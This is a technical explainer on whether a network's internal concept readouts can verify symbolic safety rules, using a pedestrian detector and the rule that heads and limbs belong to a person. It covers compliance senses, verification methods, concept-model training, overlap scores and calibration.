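# Whether a neural network's internal concepts can be used to verify that it obeys symbolic rules

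## What does it mean for a network to obey a symbolic rule?

Rule verification for neural networks means checking whether a trained network behaves as a rule written in human terms requires. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Such networks find people in camera images, and car manufacturers would like to let them operate the brakes. Safety requirements for such a car refer to heads, arms and wheels, but the network takes in pixels and returns a few labelled boxes, and neither the pixels nor the boxes have an entry for "arm". Before anyone can check a requirement about arms, somebody has to decide what the word refers to and what would count as obeying the requirement.

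The problem arose in safety work on automated driving. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the University of Bamberg, uses the example of a pedestrian detector that can start emergency braking without the driver. The example came from KI-Absicherung, a publicly funded German project on safety arguments for such detectors. The car may hit a pedestrian the detector misses, and it endangers anyone driving behind if it brakes for a pedestrian who is not there.

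Language models now raise the same question about concepts such as "making a threat". *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, lists recent work on checking in real time whether chatbot conversations and multi-agent AI workflows follow rules.

### From pixels to predicates

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, combines them and passes the results on. The numbers that an inner layer produces for a given input are its *activations*. In a typical image network, they form a stack of coarse grids over the picture, so each number corresponds to a region of it. Training determines what these numbers respond to, and nobody assigns them meanings. Schwalbe points out that a single unit usually helps encode several things at once.

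A *concept* is a property or object that people can name and recognise, such as a texture, a material, a part of an object or a whole scene. A pedestrian detector's output labels include "person" but usually not "arm", because every extra label costs money to annotate. The detector's activations may still carry information about arms, and engineers can extract it by attaching a small classifier to an inner layer, without changing the network. Such a classifier is a *concept model*, and its output for an input, or for one pixel of that input, is the *concept readout*.

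With concepts in hand one can form *predicates*, statements about an input or region that can be true or false, such as "this pixel shows an arm". A *symbolic rule* is a logical formula that relates predicates. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, took the requirement "Heads and limbs belong to a person" and wrote it as a formula about a single pixel p:

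BodyPart(p) → PartOfPerson(p)

The left side is true if p shows a head, an arm, a leg, or another body part on a list. The right side is true if the detector reports a person at some pixel q close to p. The rule allows some distance between p and q because the activation grids are coarse, and an arm readout stretched to the size of the photograph can spill over the edge of the person. The two sides draw on different parts of the network, since "person" comes from the output boxes and "arm" comes from the activations of an inner layer.

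The rule matters for cars because of occlusion. A detector that breaks it may miss people when only a hand or head is visible, which is common in city traffic.

### When an "if … then" rule holds

By convention, logicians count "if A then B" (A → B) as false only when A is true and B is false.

| Body part at this pixel? | Person detected there? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | holds |
| yes | no | breached |
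| no | yes | holds |
| no | no | holds |

In the bottom two rows the rule holds only because its condition is false. This is called *vacuous satisfaction*, and it is a long-standing problem in hardware verification. The standard example, given in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010), is the rule "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment", which is true of any system in which no request ever occurs. Replacing the "acknowledgment" part with any other statement leaves the verdict unchanged, which shows that the rule passed vacuously. The paper cites researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who found that typically 20 per cent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

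Most pixels of a street scene show asphalt, sky or brick, and the rule about limbs should hold vacuously there. The worry is that it also holds vacuously when a pixel does show an arm but the predicate "arm" comes out false. The rule also doesn't restrain a detector from reporting too many people. A detector that drew a person box around every entire image would obey the rule perfectly, but the car would never move. Catching that kind of failure requires a rule in the other direction, and Schwalbe and colleagues also tried one, that a person should have a body part.

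Concept readouts and detection scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1 rather than a plain yes or no, which complicates the table. An engineer can convert them to true or false with a threshold such as 0.5, or can treat them as *fuzzy truth values*, meaning degrees of truth, and compute with them. One of the definitions that Schwalbe and colleagues consider gives the implication the value 1 − a + ab, where a is the truth value of the condition and b that of the consequence. If the person score at a pixel is 0.1 and the arm readout is 0.9, the rule gets 0.19, a clear breach. If the arm readout is also 0.1, the rule gets 0.91. A rule can therefore be vacuously satisfied to a degree, because a weak readout gives it a high value almost regardless of the detector's score.

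Defining the implication as min(1, b/a) instead gives a score of 0.2 for an arm readout of 0.1 and a person score of 0.02, where the earlier formula gives about 0.90. Schwalbe and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that implications of this ratio-like family produced many false alarms at small truth values, so they used the other kind. Averaging makes vacuous truth a problem again, because the many empty pixels in a picture pull its mean score towards 1. When Schwalbe and colleagues looked for the least consistent images, they first discarded the pixels with alarm values near zero.

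### Three senses of compliance

The formula does not specify how to determine whether "there is an arm here" is true. If the truth value comes from the world, or in practice from a person's labels on the photograph, the rule tests *factual compliance*, meaning that the network's output is as the rule requires whenever the condition holds in the world. If it comes from the concept readout, the rule tests *internal consistency*, meaning that the output is as the rule requires whenever the readout indicates an arm. A network has *mechanistic compliance* if it computes its output by using the concept in the way the rule describes, so that the arm's representation in the activations contributes to detecting the person. Checking truth values on a set of pictures cannot establish mechanistic compliance.

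In this example, a pedestrian stands half hidden behind a parked car at dusk, with a head and one raised arm showing above the bonnet. Three of the four imaginary detectors described next pass in some senses and fail in others, and the remaining one fails in every sense.

| Detector | What happens in the scene | Factual | Internal | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk-blind | It uses limbs to find people, but a dark sleeve in poor light leaves no trace in its activations. Head and arm readouts are low; no person box. | fails | passes, vacuously | passes |
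| Torso-bound | The arm readout is high, but the later layers report a person only where there is a torso. No person box. | fails | fails | fails |
| Kerbside | The arm readout is high and the person box is correct. The box comes from the parked car and the kerb, beside which most pedestrians stood in the training images. | passes | passes | fails |
| Mirror-prone | It uses limbs and finds the pedestrian. The attached concept model also marks a wing mirror across the street as an arm, and there is no person box there. | passes | fails | passes |

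Rule checks on inner layers look most promising for the torso-bound detector. Its activations contain information about the arm that never reaches the output, so comparing the two exposes the missed pedestrian. The dusk-blind detector leaves the pedestrian in just as much danger, but the same comparison finds no error because the network detects neither the arm nor the person, which is consistent with the rule.

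With the mirror-prone detector, the error is in the concept model, and the detector itself works correctly. Schwalbe and colleagues concede that violations of a rule need not correspond to real errors. Sometimes the rule itself is wrong. A shop-window mannequin has arms, so a detector that correctly reports no person there violates "heads and limbs belong to a person", even in the factual sense. The formula omits the "usually" that people add to such sentences without thinking.

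A network that passes in the internal sense also passes in the factual sense if the readout never misses an arm, because every real arm then produces a high readout, and every high readout comes with a person box. False alarms in the readout do not invalidate this argument, though they make the check a nuisance. Misses do invalidate it, and they do the most damage when they occur in scenes where the detector also fails. The concept model's average accuracy does not show whether this happens, since a readout could find 95 per cent of all arms and still miss nearly all of those that belong to overlooked pedestrians.

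Opinions differ on the kerbside detector, whose output in this scene is exactly that of a good detector. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting of researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and colleagues from neighbouring fields, proposes that models giving a correct prediction for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. Schwalbe likewise treats faulty internal logic as a separate type of error, alongside poor generalisation and lack of robustness, and warns that biased training data can lead a network to exploit accidental correlations. A network's mechanism matters to a verifier mostly as evidence about untested scenes. Only a detector's outputs can hurt people, so its reliance on kerbs would hardly matter if somebody could check every scene the car will ever meet and confirm that it finds every pedestrian. Nobody can do that, and a detector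 that relies on kerbs is likely to fail on a pedestrian in the middle of an empty road.

### Four activities that go by the name of verification

In software engineering, verification means checking that a system meets its specified requirements, while validation means checking that it does what it is supposed to do. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to systems that combine networks with symbolic rules. A detector that satisfies a badly chosen rule passes verification but may still fail validation. The term "verification" itself covers at least four activities, which support very different conclusions.

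In the most familiar approach, a tester runs the detector on a sample of images and counts the breaches. To test factual compliance, somebody has to mark the limbs in every image. Testing internal consistency needs no such marks once the concept model exists, because the network and that model produce both sides of the rule. Either test supports a conclusion about how often breaches occur. If 3,000 scenes drawn independently and at random from the traffic in question show no breach, a statistician can claim with 95 per cent confidence that breaches occur in fewer than about one scene in a thousand. This holds only for the kind of traffic sampled, and the NSF workshop report states that test data often bear little relation to real deployment and that good measures of coverage are lacking.

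A tester can also search for counterexamples by moving the pedestrian further behind the car, dimming the light and changing the coat until the person box disappears, or by having an optimisation program do so. This is called falsification, and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, groups it with the estimation of failure probabilities as failure analysis by sampling. A single genuine counterexample refutes the claim that the detector always obeys the rule, but a search that finds none leaves the claim open, because the search may have been a poor one. Counterexamples can also reveal faults in the rule itself, as the mannequin would. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a loop in which counterexamples expose incomplete specifications and invalid assumptions, which engineers then repair before testing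 again.

Proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has ever photographed. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) gives the usual form. Let N be the network, P a condition on its inputs and Q the *opposite* of the behaviour one wants from its outputs. The verifier, here a program, determines whether

∃x : P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

that is, whether some input x meets the condition and leads to the unwanted behaviour. If the program establishes that no such x exists, the network behaves correctly on every input that satisfies P. (It also returns this answer if no input satisfies P at all, which is the missing request over again.) Existing programs of this kind can cope only with fairly small networks, far below the size of current general-purpose models. The pedestrian rule adds a difficulty of its own, since P would have to mean "this image shows an arm",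 and no one knows how to write that as a formula over pixel values. The NSF workshop report makes the general point that formal verification often cannot handle properties with a human meaning, because they typically have no analytical form. What one can write down is a condition such as "differs from this photograph by at most so much in brightness at each pixel", and the proof then covers the surroundings of one photograph.

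Runtime monitoring happens while the car is driving. *Automata based validation techniques* contrasts it with model checking, a way of verifying circuits and code that yields a counterexample when the design is faulty; a runtime check compares only the current execution with the specification. The monitor that Schwalbe and colleagues built computes the degree to which the rule fails at each pixel of the current image, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. No one labels arms by hand while the car is driving, so a monitor of this kind can check internal consistency but not factual compliance, and it would raise no alarm for the dusk-blind detector. In the system that Schwalbe describes, the monitor feeds a voting component, which makes the final decision about braking. Engineers have to set the threshold from earlier tests. If it is too low, the car brakes for wing mirrors, and if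 it is too high, the monitor raises no alarm for half-hidden pedestrians whose arms the readout did pick up.

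## Why would a verifier need the network's own concepts?

The monitor that Schwalbe and colleagues built takes "person" from the detector's output and "arm" from its inner layers. An engineer could look for arms without using the detector's inner layers, for instance by running a second network on the same camera image. Researchers usually justify using the inner layers with the hypothesis that a verifier has to work with the concepts a network has formed there, because people write safety requirements in concepts and the network's inputs and outputs lack most of them.

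### Where the hypothesis comes from

Schwalbe and Schels (2020), at the car supplier Continental, proposed an early version of this approach in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*. ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, and they judged its recommended methods insufficient for networks whose workings nobody can read. Formal verification, for example, needs a formal language whose terms refer to a program's inputs, outputs or intermediate values, and neural networks seldom come with one. They planned to pick concepts that matter for the task, tie each one to a pattern in the network's activations, write rules in terms of these concepts and check them with an automatic solver. If the network broke a rule, engineers would retrain it. They also wanted to split large networks at layers with readable concepts, because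 small networks are easier to verify.

They tested only one step, finding the concepts. They trained a small network to recognise 15 kinds of traffic sign, with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Its output labels were for whole signs, such as a particular speed limit, not single digits. But a concept model attached to an inner layer could locate the digit 3 with an overlap score of 0.47, where 1 means the marked areas match the true ones exactly and 0 means they don't overlap at all. Two years later Schwalbe still described the retraining scheme as a proposal without experimental support.

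Others had a similar idea at about the same time. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) studies a network developed by Audi that computes where a car should drive next. Conditions on camera images are hard to express as constraints, so the paper attaches a classifier to layers near the output and trains it to recognise whether an image has a given property.

Schwalbe's work states the hypothesis in both strong and weak forms. In 2020 Schwalbe and Schels claimed that evidence of a sensible internal structure "is required", because the range of possible inputs is so complex. By "sensible" they meant beneficial or necessary for the task in experts' judgement, as telling digits apart is for reading speed limits. The introduction to Schwalbe's thesis calls opening the black box "inevitable" for sufficient confidence in safety, but the thesis's main hypothesis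 is only that concept methods can "substantially contribute" to a safety argument. That claim is much weaker, and a good reason to believe it may not be a reason to believe that opening the black box is necessary.

### The specification problem

Researchers in formal verification had run into this difficulty in their own work. A verifier checks a system against a specification, which is a rigorous description of the behaviour one wants. A specification is easy to write for a program that sorts a list. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Seshia, Desai and colleagues consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to write one for a network that imitates human perception. Nobody knows how to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values, just as nobody knows how to define "arm" that way. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that anyone who could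 define correctness in this way would probably no longer need a neural network.

Much of the research has avoided this problem by verifying robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input should not change the output. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls finding a suitable formalisation one of the biggest challenges in verifying networks, and then formalises robustness. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), robustness against deliberately chosen changes is still the property that verification tools address most. Checking it doesn't require a definition of, say, a pedestrian, because the verifier compares the network's answer on one picture with its answer on a slightly altered copy. That comparison doesn't establish that the first answer was right.

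Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole car instead. For an emergency brake they write, in slightly different notation,

G [ moving → distance(car, object) > Δ ]

where G means "at all times" and Δ is the minimum safe distance. This is precise, and it mentions neither pixels nor limbs. But it is a requirement on the brakes, the controller and the detector together, and it does not say what the detector must output for a given picture. In earlier work, members of the group had derived constraints on a network's inputs from such system-level rules. They say that these constraints tell a tester where to look for counterexamples and do not amount to a specification of the network.

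To connect the two levels, they propose describing scenes before making pictures of them. A scene description s lists the road users, their properties and the layout of the road, and a rendering procedure R turns it into an image R(s). One can then require that similar scenes lead to similar outputs, even if the images differ in many pixels. In the same notation, the pedestrian rule would become

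∀s : Arm(s) → Person(f(R(s)))

where f is the detector. The truth value of "there is an arm here" comes from the scene description, because whoever wrote the description put the arm there. The verifier never opens the network. In 2018 Seshia and colleagues called the existing work on such scene descriptions very preliminary, and a rendered street is of course not a real one. Still, the proposal offers a way of obtaining the missing predicate that the argument for internal concepts has to reckon with.

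### The argument and its premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Safety requirements refer to concepts.
2. A verifier can check a rule only if something computable settles the truth of each predicate in it.
3. A camera network takes in pixels, which are not symbols, and its outputs name only a few classes.
4. A trained network encodes the concepts relevant to its task in its inner layers.

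Therefore the verifier must use those layers.

Many requirements refer to concepts, as Schwalbe says, but not all do. The braking requirement above, for example, refers to motion and distance, which instruments can measure. Engineers derived the rule about heads and limbs from anatomy to catch detectors that overlook half-hidden people. If the rule is hard to check, they can look for another test that addresses the same danger, such as counting how many half-hidden people the detector misses.

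It is reasonable to require something computable for a monitor in a moving car. But before the car is on the road, a person can work out the truth values by hand from a set of photographs, though this takes effort.

A network's inputs and outputs sometimes already include the concepts a rule needs. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a loan network that should not reject one applicant and accept another who earns strictly less, all else being equal. Income is already an input, so nobody has to search the inner layers for it. Camera networks lack such inputs, but a manufacturer could pay for arm labels and train the detector to report arms. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, object that extra outputs may take considerable data and tuning, and that engineers may not know at training time which concepts a later rule will mention. Engineers can attach a concept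 model after training, when a new rule calls for it, without retraining the detector as a new output class would require.

The claim that networks encode the relevant concepts has some theoretical support. Take a street scene with a parked car and no pedestrian, and a second picture that is identical except that a face shows above the car, so the right answers differ. If the network's activations were the same for both pictures, its outputs would be too, and one would be wrong. Schwalbe uses this reasoning to require that a detector encode every concept that can change the right answer. A detector that handles both pictures correctly must carry some trace of the face, but the trace need not be a concept that a small classifier can pick out. For example, the network might merge faces, hats and rucksacks into a single signal for "probably a person". The reasoning also gives no grounds to expect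 any trace for pictures that the detector gets wrong, which matter most to a verifier.

Measurements also leave the matter open. Schwalbe concludes that a concept model could read each relevant concept she examined well from at least one layer. In one of the detectors, however, the best overlap scores were 0.28 for legs, 0.25 for eyes and only 0.09 for wrists. Small objects on a coarse grid inevitably score badly, so the wrist score may understate what the network encodes. The way the concept model is trained can also lower a score. In the traffic-sign experiment, the score for the digit 3 fell from 0.47 to 0.09 when Schwalbe and Schels left out a preliminary training phase for the concept model. Failing to find a concept therefore doesn't show that the network lacks it, although researchers working on a driving network did fail to read out some of the concepts they wanted.

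### The missing premise

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the verifier might get the missing predicate from outside the network. Schwalbe's own summary allows for this, since it says that checking symbolic knowledge requires a mapping from concepts to inputs, outputs *or* intermediate outputs. To show that the verifier must use the network's own concepts, the argument needs a fifth premise, that no outside source can supply the predicate.

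For factual compliance, that premise cannot be true in principle. The network computes its activations from the image, so they contain no information about the scene that the image lacks. Dankworth and Schwalbe define a concept readout as a composition, which in simplified notation is

c(x) = g(h(x))

where h stands for the network's layers up to the chosen one and g for the concept model. The composition as a whole is a function from pictures to arm scores. An engineer could copy h and g to another computer and use the copy as a separate arm detector, and it would give exactly the same readings.

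The remaining case for using the network's own concepts is practical, and it is fairly good. Concept models need few labels and add almost no computing time. Dankworth and Schwalbe point out that training separate networks for the concepts takes more effort. They also expect vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, to have trouble with terms for similar-looking shapes, such as "circle" and "octagon". In other cases, though, an outside source may be more accurate. A second network trained on different data might recognise the dark sleeve at dusk that left no trace in the detector's activations.

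Some checks do require the activations by definition, such as internal consistency, which compares the output with the readout. Schwalbe also lists requirements on the encoding itself. For instance, the pattern for "arm" should resemble the pattern for "leg" more than the pattern for "eye", and the encoding of legs should not depend on how far away a person stands. A verifier cannot check these requirements from person boxes. But they matter for safety only if breaking them correlates with missed pedestrians or needless braking, which a verifier has to test the outputs to find out.

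### Right answers for wrong reasons

The kerbside detector, which found the pedestrian at dusk because of the parked car and the kerb, gives a better reason to look inside the network. A workshop paper reprinted in Schwalbe's thesis describes a similar, hypothetical detector that has learned from biased data to report pedestrians below all traffic lights. The thesis also describes a hypothetical detector that relies on street lights and overlooks people at crossings without them. These two examples illustrate a real weakness of testing.

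A tester who draws conclusions about untested scenes has to assume, for example, that a detector which finds a pedestrian would still find her if a distant traffic light changed. Whether this is safe to assume depends on whether the detector responds to heads and limbs or to traffic lights.

This is an argument for checking mechanistic compliance, which the limb rule does not do, since the kerbside detector passes it. To learn what the person box depends on, a verifier has to change either an activation or the picture and observe the result. If the box disappears when an editor paints over the kerb, the detector relied on the kerb, and this test requires no access to the network's layers. The verifier does need that access to test whether the network's internal representation of the arm contributes to the box.

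Dankworth and Schwalbe describe a rule violation that tests of the output would miss. Their rule is that a sign that isn't octagonal is not a stop sign. They propose searching for a tiny change to a picture of a stop sign after which the network still answers "stop sign", but the concept model, which reads concepts from the network's internals, no longer detects an octagon. The answer would be correct but would break the rule. This might mean that the network doesn't need the shape to recognise the sign. It might equally mean that the change caused an error in the concept model, which the network doesn't depend on. Dankworth and Schwalbe cite earlier work in which such changes misled concept-based tools. Their position paper reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence on which explanation is more common.

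### Which errors show in the outputs?

Schwalbe's thesis distinguishes its three types of error by the images that reveal them. It starts from a reference distribution, a range of images on which the network performs as expected. By default, this is the network's training data. A weakness must cause errors on some other range of images, where the network performs considerably worse.

| Type of error | What sets the failing images apart | Example |
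|---|---|---|
| Simple generalisation | A few attributes that people can name, or nothing if the network performs badly everywhere | The detector fails at night or in rain |
| Robustness | Slight changes that carry no meaning for people | Faint noise makes the person box disappear |
| Internal representation and logic | A situation that a symbolic rule describes | The detector misses people when only the head is visible |

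By this definition, each of these weaknesses produces wrong outputs on some set of images. A tester who has those images, with the pedestrians marked, can expose the weakness without examining the network's internals. For the error in the last row, the tester only needs to photograph people behind parked cars and count how many the network fails to box.

It is hard to think of the right images to test. Schwalbe considers errors of internal logic hard to find because the network is opaque. Concept readouts could help by picking out suspicious pictures from a large unlabelled collection. They could also help identify an error's cause. Suppose a detector misses people when only their heads are visible. It may have been trained on too few such pictures to form a usable representation of a lone head, or it may represent the head but fail to connect it with a person. The output lacks the same boxes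 in both cases. Schwalbe concedes that simple generalisation errors can be closely related to logical ones, but a readout gives an engineer at least some indication of which repair to try.

### Needed, sufficient or useful

To show that internal concepts are *needed*, one must find a requirement that a verifier can check with readouts but not with outside sources. For factual compliance, the need could only be practical, for instance because every affordable arm detector is worse than the readout. One successful check from outside refutes the claim of need for that rule. The case for using internal concepts is stronger for claims about mechanism, but it supports experiments on the activations, not just comparisons of readouts with outputs.

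If the network's own concepts were *sufficient* for verification, passing the rule check would show that the network obeys the rule in the world. Schwalbe doesn't claim this, and the thesis ends by listing robustness, representative data and changes of environment among the unsolved problems. The most telling evidence would come from pedestrians whom the detector missed although their limbs were visible. Suppose a tester collects 200 of them and finds a high arm readout for 120. The limb rule could then expose at most 60 per cent of these misses, and the other 80 pedestrians would go unnoticed whatever alarm threshold the engineers chose.

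The easiest claim to support is that the network's own concepts are *useful*, but supporting it requires a comparison. An engineer who can afford a thousand labelled pictures could use pictures with the arms marked to train a concept model, or pictures of half-hidden pedestrians to test the detector directly. An experiment showing that the limb rule catches some errors isn't enough to choose between these options unless it also reports how many errors the direct test would have caught and how many false alarms each method raised.

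## How are concepts read from a trained network, and how accurately?

To build a concept model for "arm", an engineer needs a trained detector, photographs with the arms marked, and a simple classifier that reads the detector's activations. A large classifier could learn to recognise arms for itself from the traces of the image that survive in an inner layer, so its success would be poor evidence about the detector. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods, defines concept models as simple so that they do not add a second opaque component to the one under examination. The usual choice is a linear model, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

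### Training a concept model

The engineer starts by choosing a layer. Layers close to the input respond mainly to colours and textures, and deeper ones to objects and their parts, but finding the best layer for a particular concept takes some trial and error. Schwalbe and colleagues read eyes, legs and ankles from one layer of the larger of their two detectors, and arms and wrists from a deeper one.

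The labelled examples came from MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which annotators had marked people's joints. The mask for "arm" was a line joining the shoulder, elbow and wrist, with a width of 5 per cent of the person's estimated height. The masks for eyes, wrists and ankles were filled circles of the same width. Joints that annotators had recorded as hidden counted as absent.

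The engineer then runs the photographs through the detector without changing any of its weights. Each grid in a layer's activations comes from one *filter*. At a grid cell p this gives a list of numbers a(p), one from each filter, and the concept model turns the list into a score:

s(p) = σ(w · a(p) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight per filter, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer had only three filters, with weights 1.5, −1 and 0.5, and b = −2. A cell with activations 2, 0.5 and 1 gets 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 1, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.73. A cell with activations 0.2, 1 and 0.4 gets −2.5, which becomes a score of 0.08.

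Training adjusts w and b so that the scores are high inside the masks and low outside them. For a layer with 256 filters, training sets 257 numbers. Schwalbe and colleagues enlarged the output to the size of the mask before comparing the two, and made at most seven passes through the training photographs.

The concept model is a 1×1 convolution, meaning that it applies the same weights at every cell. It doesn't receive the cell's position in the picture, so it can learn that arms usually appear at a certain height only if the detector's activations carry information about position.

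### From single filters to directions

Early work looked for concepts in single filters. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) matched each filter of a network with a concept from a fixed list. But a network can spread a concept over many filters, so Net2Vec (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) looked for a weighted combination of filters, which is the w in the formula above.

In the same year, Kim and colleagues introduced *concept activation vectors*. They also trained a linear classifier, but on all the activations in a layer at once, so it classifies the image as a whole. The classifier has one weight per activation, so the weights and the activations can both be pictured as arrows in the same many-dimensional space. The arrow formed by the weights is the concept vector, and it points in the direction activations move as the concept becomes more evident.

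Knowing only that a concept appears somewhere in an image is of little use for checking a rule about pixels, because an arm on the left and a detected person on the right would satisfy the rule. Schwalbe started the safety work from Net2Vec because it locates concepts and can work with few labelled examples, but it had to be adapted for large detectors, high-resolution photographs and small parts of objects. Schwalbe presented an adapted method in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021), which also introduced the body-part masks drawn from joints. The paper reports that the representations in Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, and in two older image networks hardly depended on how large a person appeared. This matters for road safety because a concept model that worked only on people close to the camera would be useless while the car still had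 time to brake.

### Networks that have to output concepts

An alternative is to build the concepts into the network from the start. A *concept bottleneck model* has a layer in which each unit stands for one named concept, and training penalises differences between each unit's value and its concept's label. The later layers receive only these values. A pedestrian detector of this kind would compute scores for heads, arms and legs, then use them to predict whether a person is present.

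A concept bottleneck would make some checks much easier because the concept scores are part of the computation, so a verifier could examine the fairly small function that leads from them to the answer. Deleting an attached concept model would not change how the detector runs, and it remains an open question whether the detector uses the information that the model reads. Bottlenecks, however, have a problem called leakage, in which the concept scores carry information that their labels don't describe.

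As with extra output classes, somebody has to choose and label the concepts before training the network. A fixed list is unlikely to contain everything that helps to recognise a person, so one extension of the method adds unlabelled units, which learn whatever the named concepts leave out. A manufacturer that has already trained a detector would have to build a new network to use a bottleneck.

### How well the readouts match real body parts

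The usual measure of a predicted mask is *intersection over union*. It divides the area that the true and the predicted mask share by the area that at least one of them covers. If an arm covers 100 pixels and the concept model marks 100, of which 50 lie on the arm, the intersection is 50, the union is 150 and the score is 0.33. Schwalbe and colleagues added up the intersections and unions over all test images before dividing:

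IoU = Σ |Mᵢ ∩ Pᵢ| / Σ |Mᵢ ∪ Pᵢ|

where Mᵢ is the true mask for image i and Pᵢ the predicted one. They turned the scores into yes-or-no masks at the standard threshold of 0.5 and at the threshold that worked best on a separate set of images. Besides Mask R-CNN they tested EfficientDet D1, a detector about a third of its size.

| Concept | Mask R-CNN, best threshold | Mask R-CNN, 0.5 | EfficientDet D1, best threshold | EfficientDet D1, 0.5 |
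|---|---|---|---|---|
| eye | 0.436 | 0.424 | 0.340 | 0.296 |
| arm | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.305 | 0.242 |
| leg | 0.326 | 0.264 | 0.310 | 0.246 |
| ankle | 0.210 | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.059 |
| wrist | 0.184 | 0.119 | 0.150 | 0.069 |

The 100-pixel example almost exactly matches Mask R-CNN's score for arms. If we again assume that the predicted and true areas are the same size, about 61 of 100 marked pixels would be right for eyes and 31 for wrists. For EfficientDet D1, the figure for wrists would be 26. For comparison, the areas inside the detectors' person boxes scored 0.810 and 0.684.

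These scores are low, but small errors in position greatly reduce the score when the target is small. A predicted wrist with the right size and shape, displaced by half its width, scores only 0.24. For a person 200 pixels tall, that is an error of five pixels, often less than the width of one cell in the activation grid. The true masks are also crude. They draw an arm as a line of fixed width, which is too thin for an arm in a padded winter coat, so even a perfect readout of real arms would score below 1.

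The overlap score doesn't distinguish false detections from misses, and the difference matters a great deal for the limb rule. A concept model can score 0.33 by marking every arm pixel plus twice as many pixels that don't belong to arms, or by marking a third of the arm pixels and nothing else. Misses are the more dangerous error, but even they can be harmless. If the model marks the hand and forearm of every pedestrian but never the upper arm, the rule can still fail at a marked pixel for each overlooked person. If the model marks a third of all arms completely and misses the rest, the arms of two thirds of the overlooked pedestrians with visible arms trigger no alarm.

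The overlap score doesn't show how many overlooked pedestrians have a high readout somewhere on a visible arm. It adds up pixels over all images, so people in the foreground, who have far more arm pixels than distant pedestrians, dominate it. The test set for each concept also contained only images in which that concept appears, so if a model marked arms on an empty street, this would not lower its score. The training images were selected the same way, so the arm model was never trained on an image without arms.

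The rule joins the five readouts with "or", which compensates for some errors. A missed wrist does no harm if the arm around it gets a high score. But a false alarm from any one of the five is also enough to satisfy the "or".

### When a score can serve as a degree of truth

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the concept is present. For example, about 70 per cent of pixels with an arm score of about 0.7 should show an arm. Networks often give scores that are too extreme. Suppose a concept model gives 0.9 to pixels of which only half show an arm, and the detector's person score there is 0.1. The formula 1 − a + ab then gives the limb rule a value of 0.19, whereas a calibrated arm score of 0.5 would give 0.55. An alarm set to go off below 0.5 would therefore go off only with the uncalibrated score.

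Schwalbe and colleagues argue that a fuzzy truth value should at least be higher when a statement is closer to the truth, and that scores may not meet this requirement without calibration. They measured calibration by grouping pixels with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share of its pixels that actually show the concept. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these differences, weighted by group size, and the *maximum calibration error* is the largest difference.

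The choice of training objective made a large difference to calibration. Body parts fill only a small part of most photographs, so a model that predicts "no arm" everywhere is correct for nearly every pixel. Some objectives counteract this by giving the rare pixels more weight or by directly rewarding overlap between the predicted and true regions. For Mask R-CNN, the maximum calibration error, averaged over the concepts, was 0.621 with Dice, which rewards overlap, 0.879 with a class-balanced objective, and 0.146 with ordinary cross-entropy, which treats all pixels alike.

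The Dice models had an expected calibration error of only 0.010, probably because almost all the pixels in the average are empty and have scores near zero. Despite this low average, the models could be badly calibrated on the few pixels with intermediate scores, on which a fuzzy rule depends most.

Dice also had an advantage at the standard threshold of 0.5, where its average overlap was 0.263, compared with an average of about 0.24 across the five cross-entropy figures for Mask R-CNN in the table above. Cross-entropy did better only with a tuned threshold, at about 0.30 against 0.265 for Dice. Schwalbe and colleagues preferred cross-entropy because they needed scores they could use in calculations.

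They also tried to correct the scores after training with the Laplace approximation. This method replaces the single best set of weights with a bell-shaped distribution around it and averages the scores over that distribution. The averaging makes scores less confident where the training data leave the weights uncertain, and it takes little computation because a concept model has so few weights. It somewhat improved the badly calibrated models, but for cross-entropy the maximum error fell only from 0.146 to 0.140.

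Calibrated scores for a hard-to-read concept can be high enough to count as detections but too low to trigger an alarm when a rule is broken. With calibrated scores, marking one more pixel with score p adds p to the expected intersection and 1 − p to the expected union. This improves an overlap of J whenever p/(1 − p) is greater than J, so the best threshold is J/(1 + J). For wrists in Mask R-CNN, this threshold is 0.16, which would explain why the overlap drops so much at a threshold of 0.5. A wrist score of 0.2 would then count as a detection. But in the limb rule, if no other body part has a higher score, a wrist score of 0.2 gives a truth value of at least 0.8 even when the detector reports no person. The rule is vacuously satisfied to a high degree because the calibrated score is low. An engineer who calibrates the readouts therefore has to adjust the alarm threshold to match.

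Calibration also does not turn the value of the rule into a probability. The formula 1 − a + ab gives the probability that the rule holds only if "arm here" and "person here" are independent events, and they are far from independent because nearly every arm belongs to a person. The value is better understood as a measure of how strongly the readout and the detector disagree.

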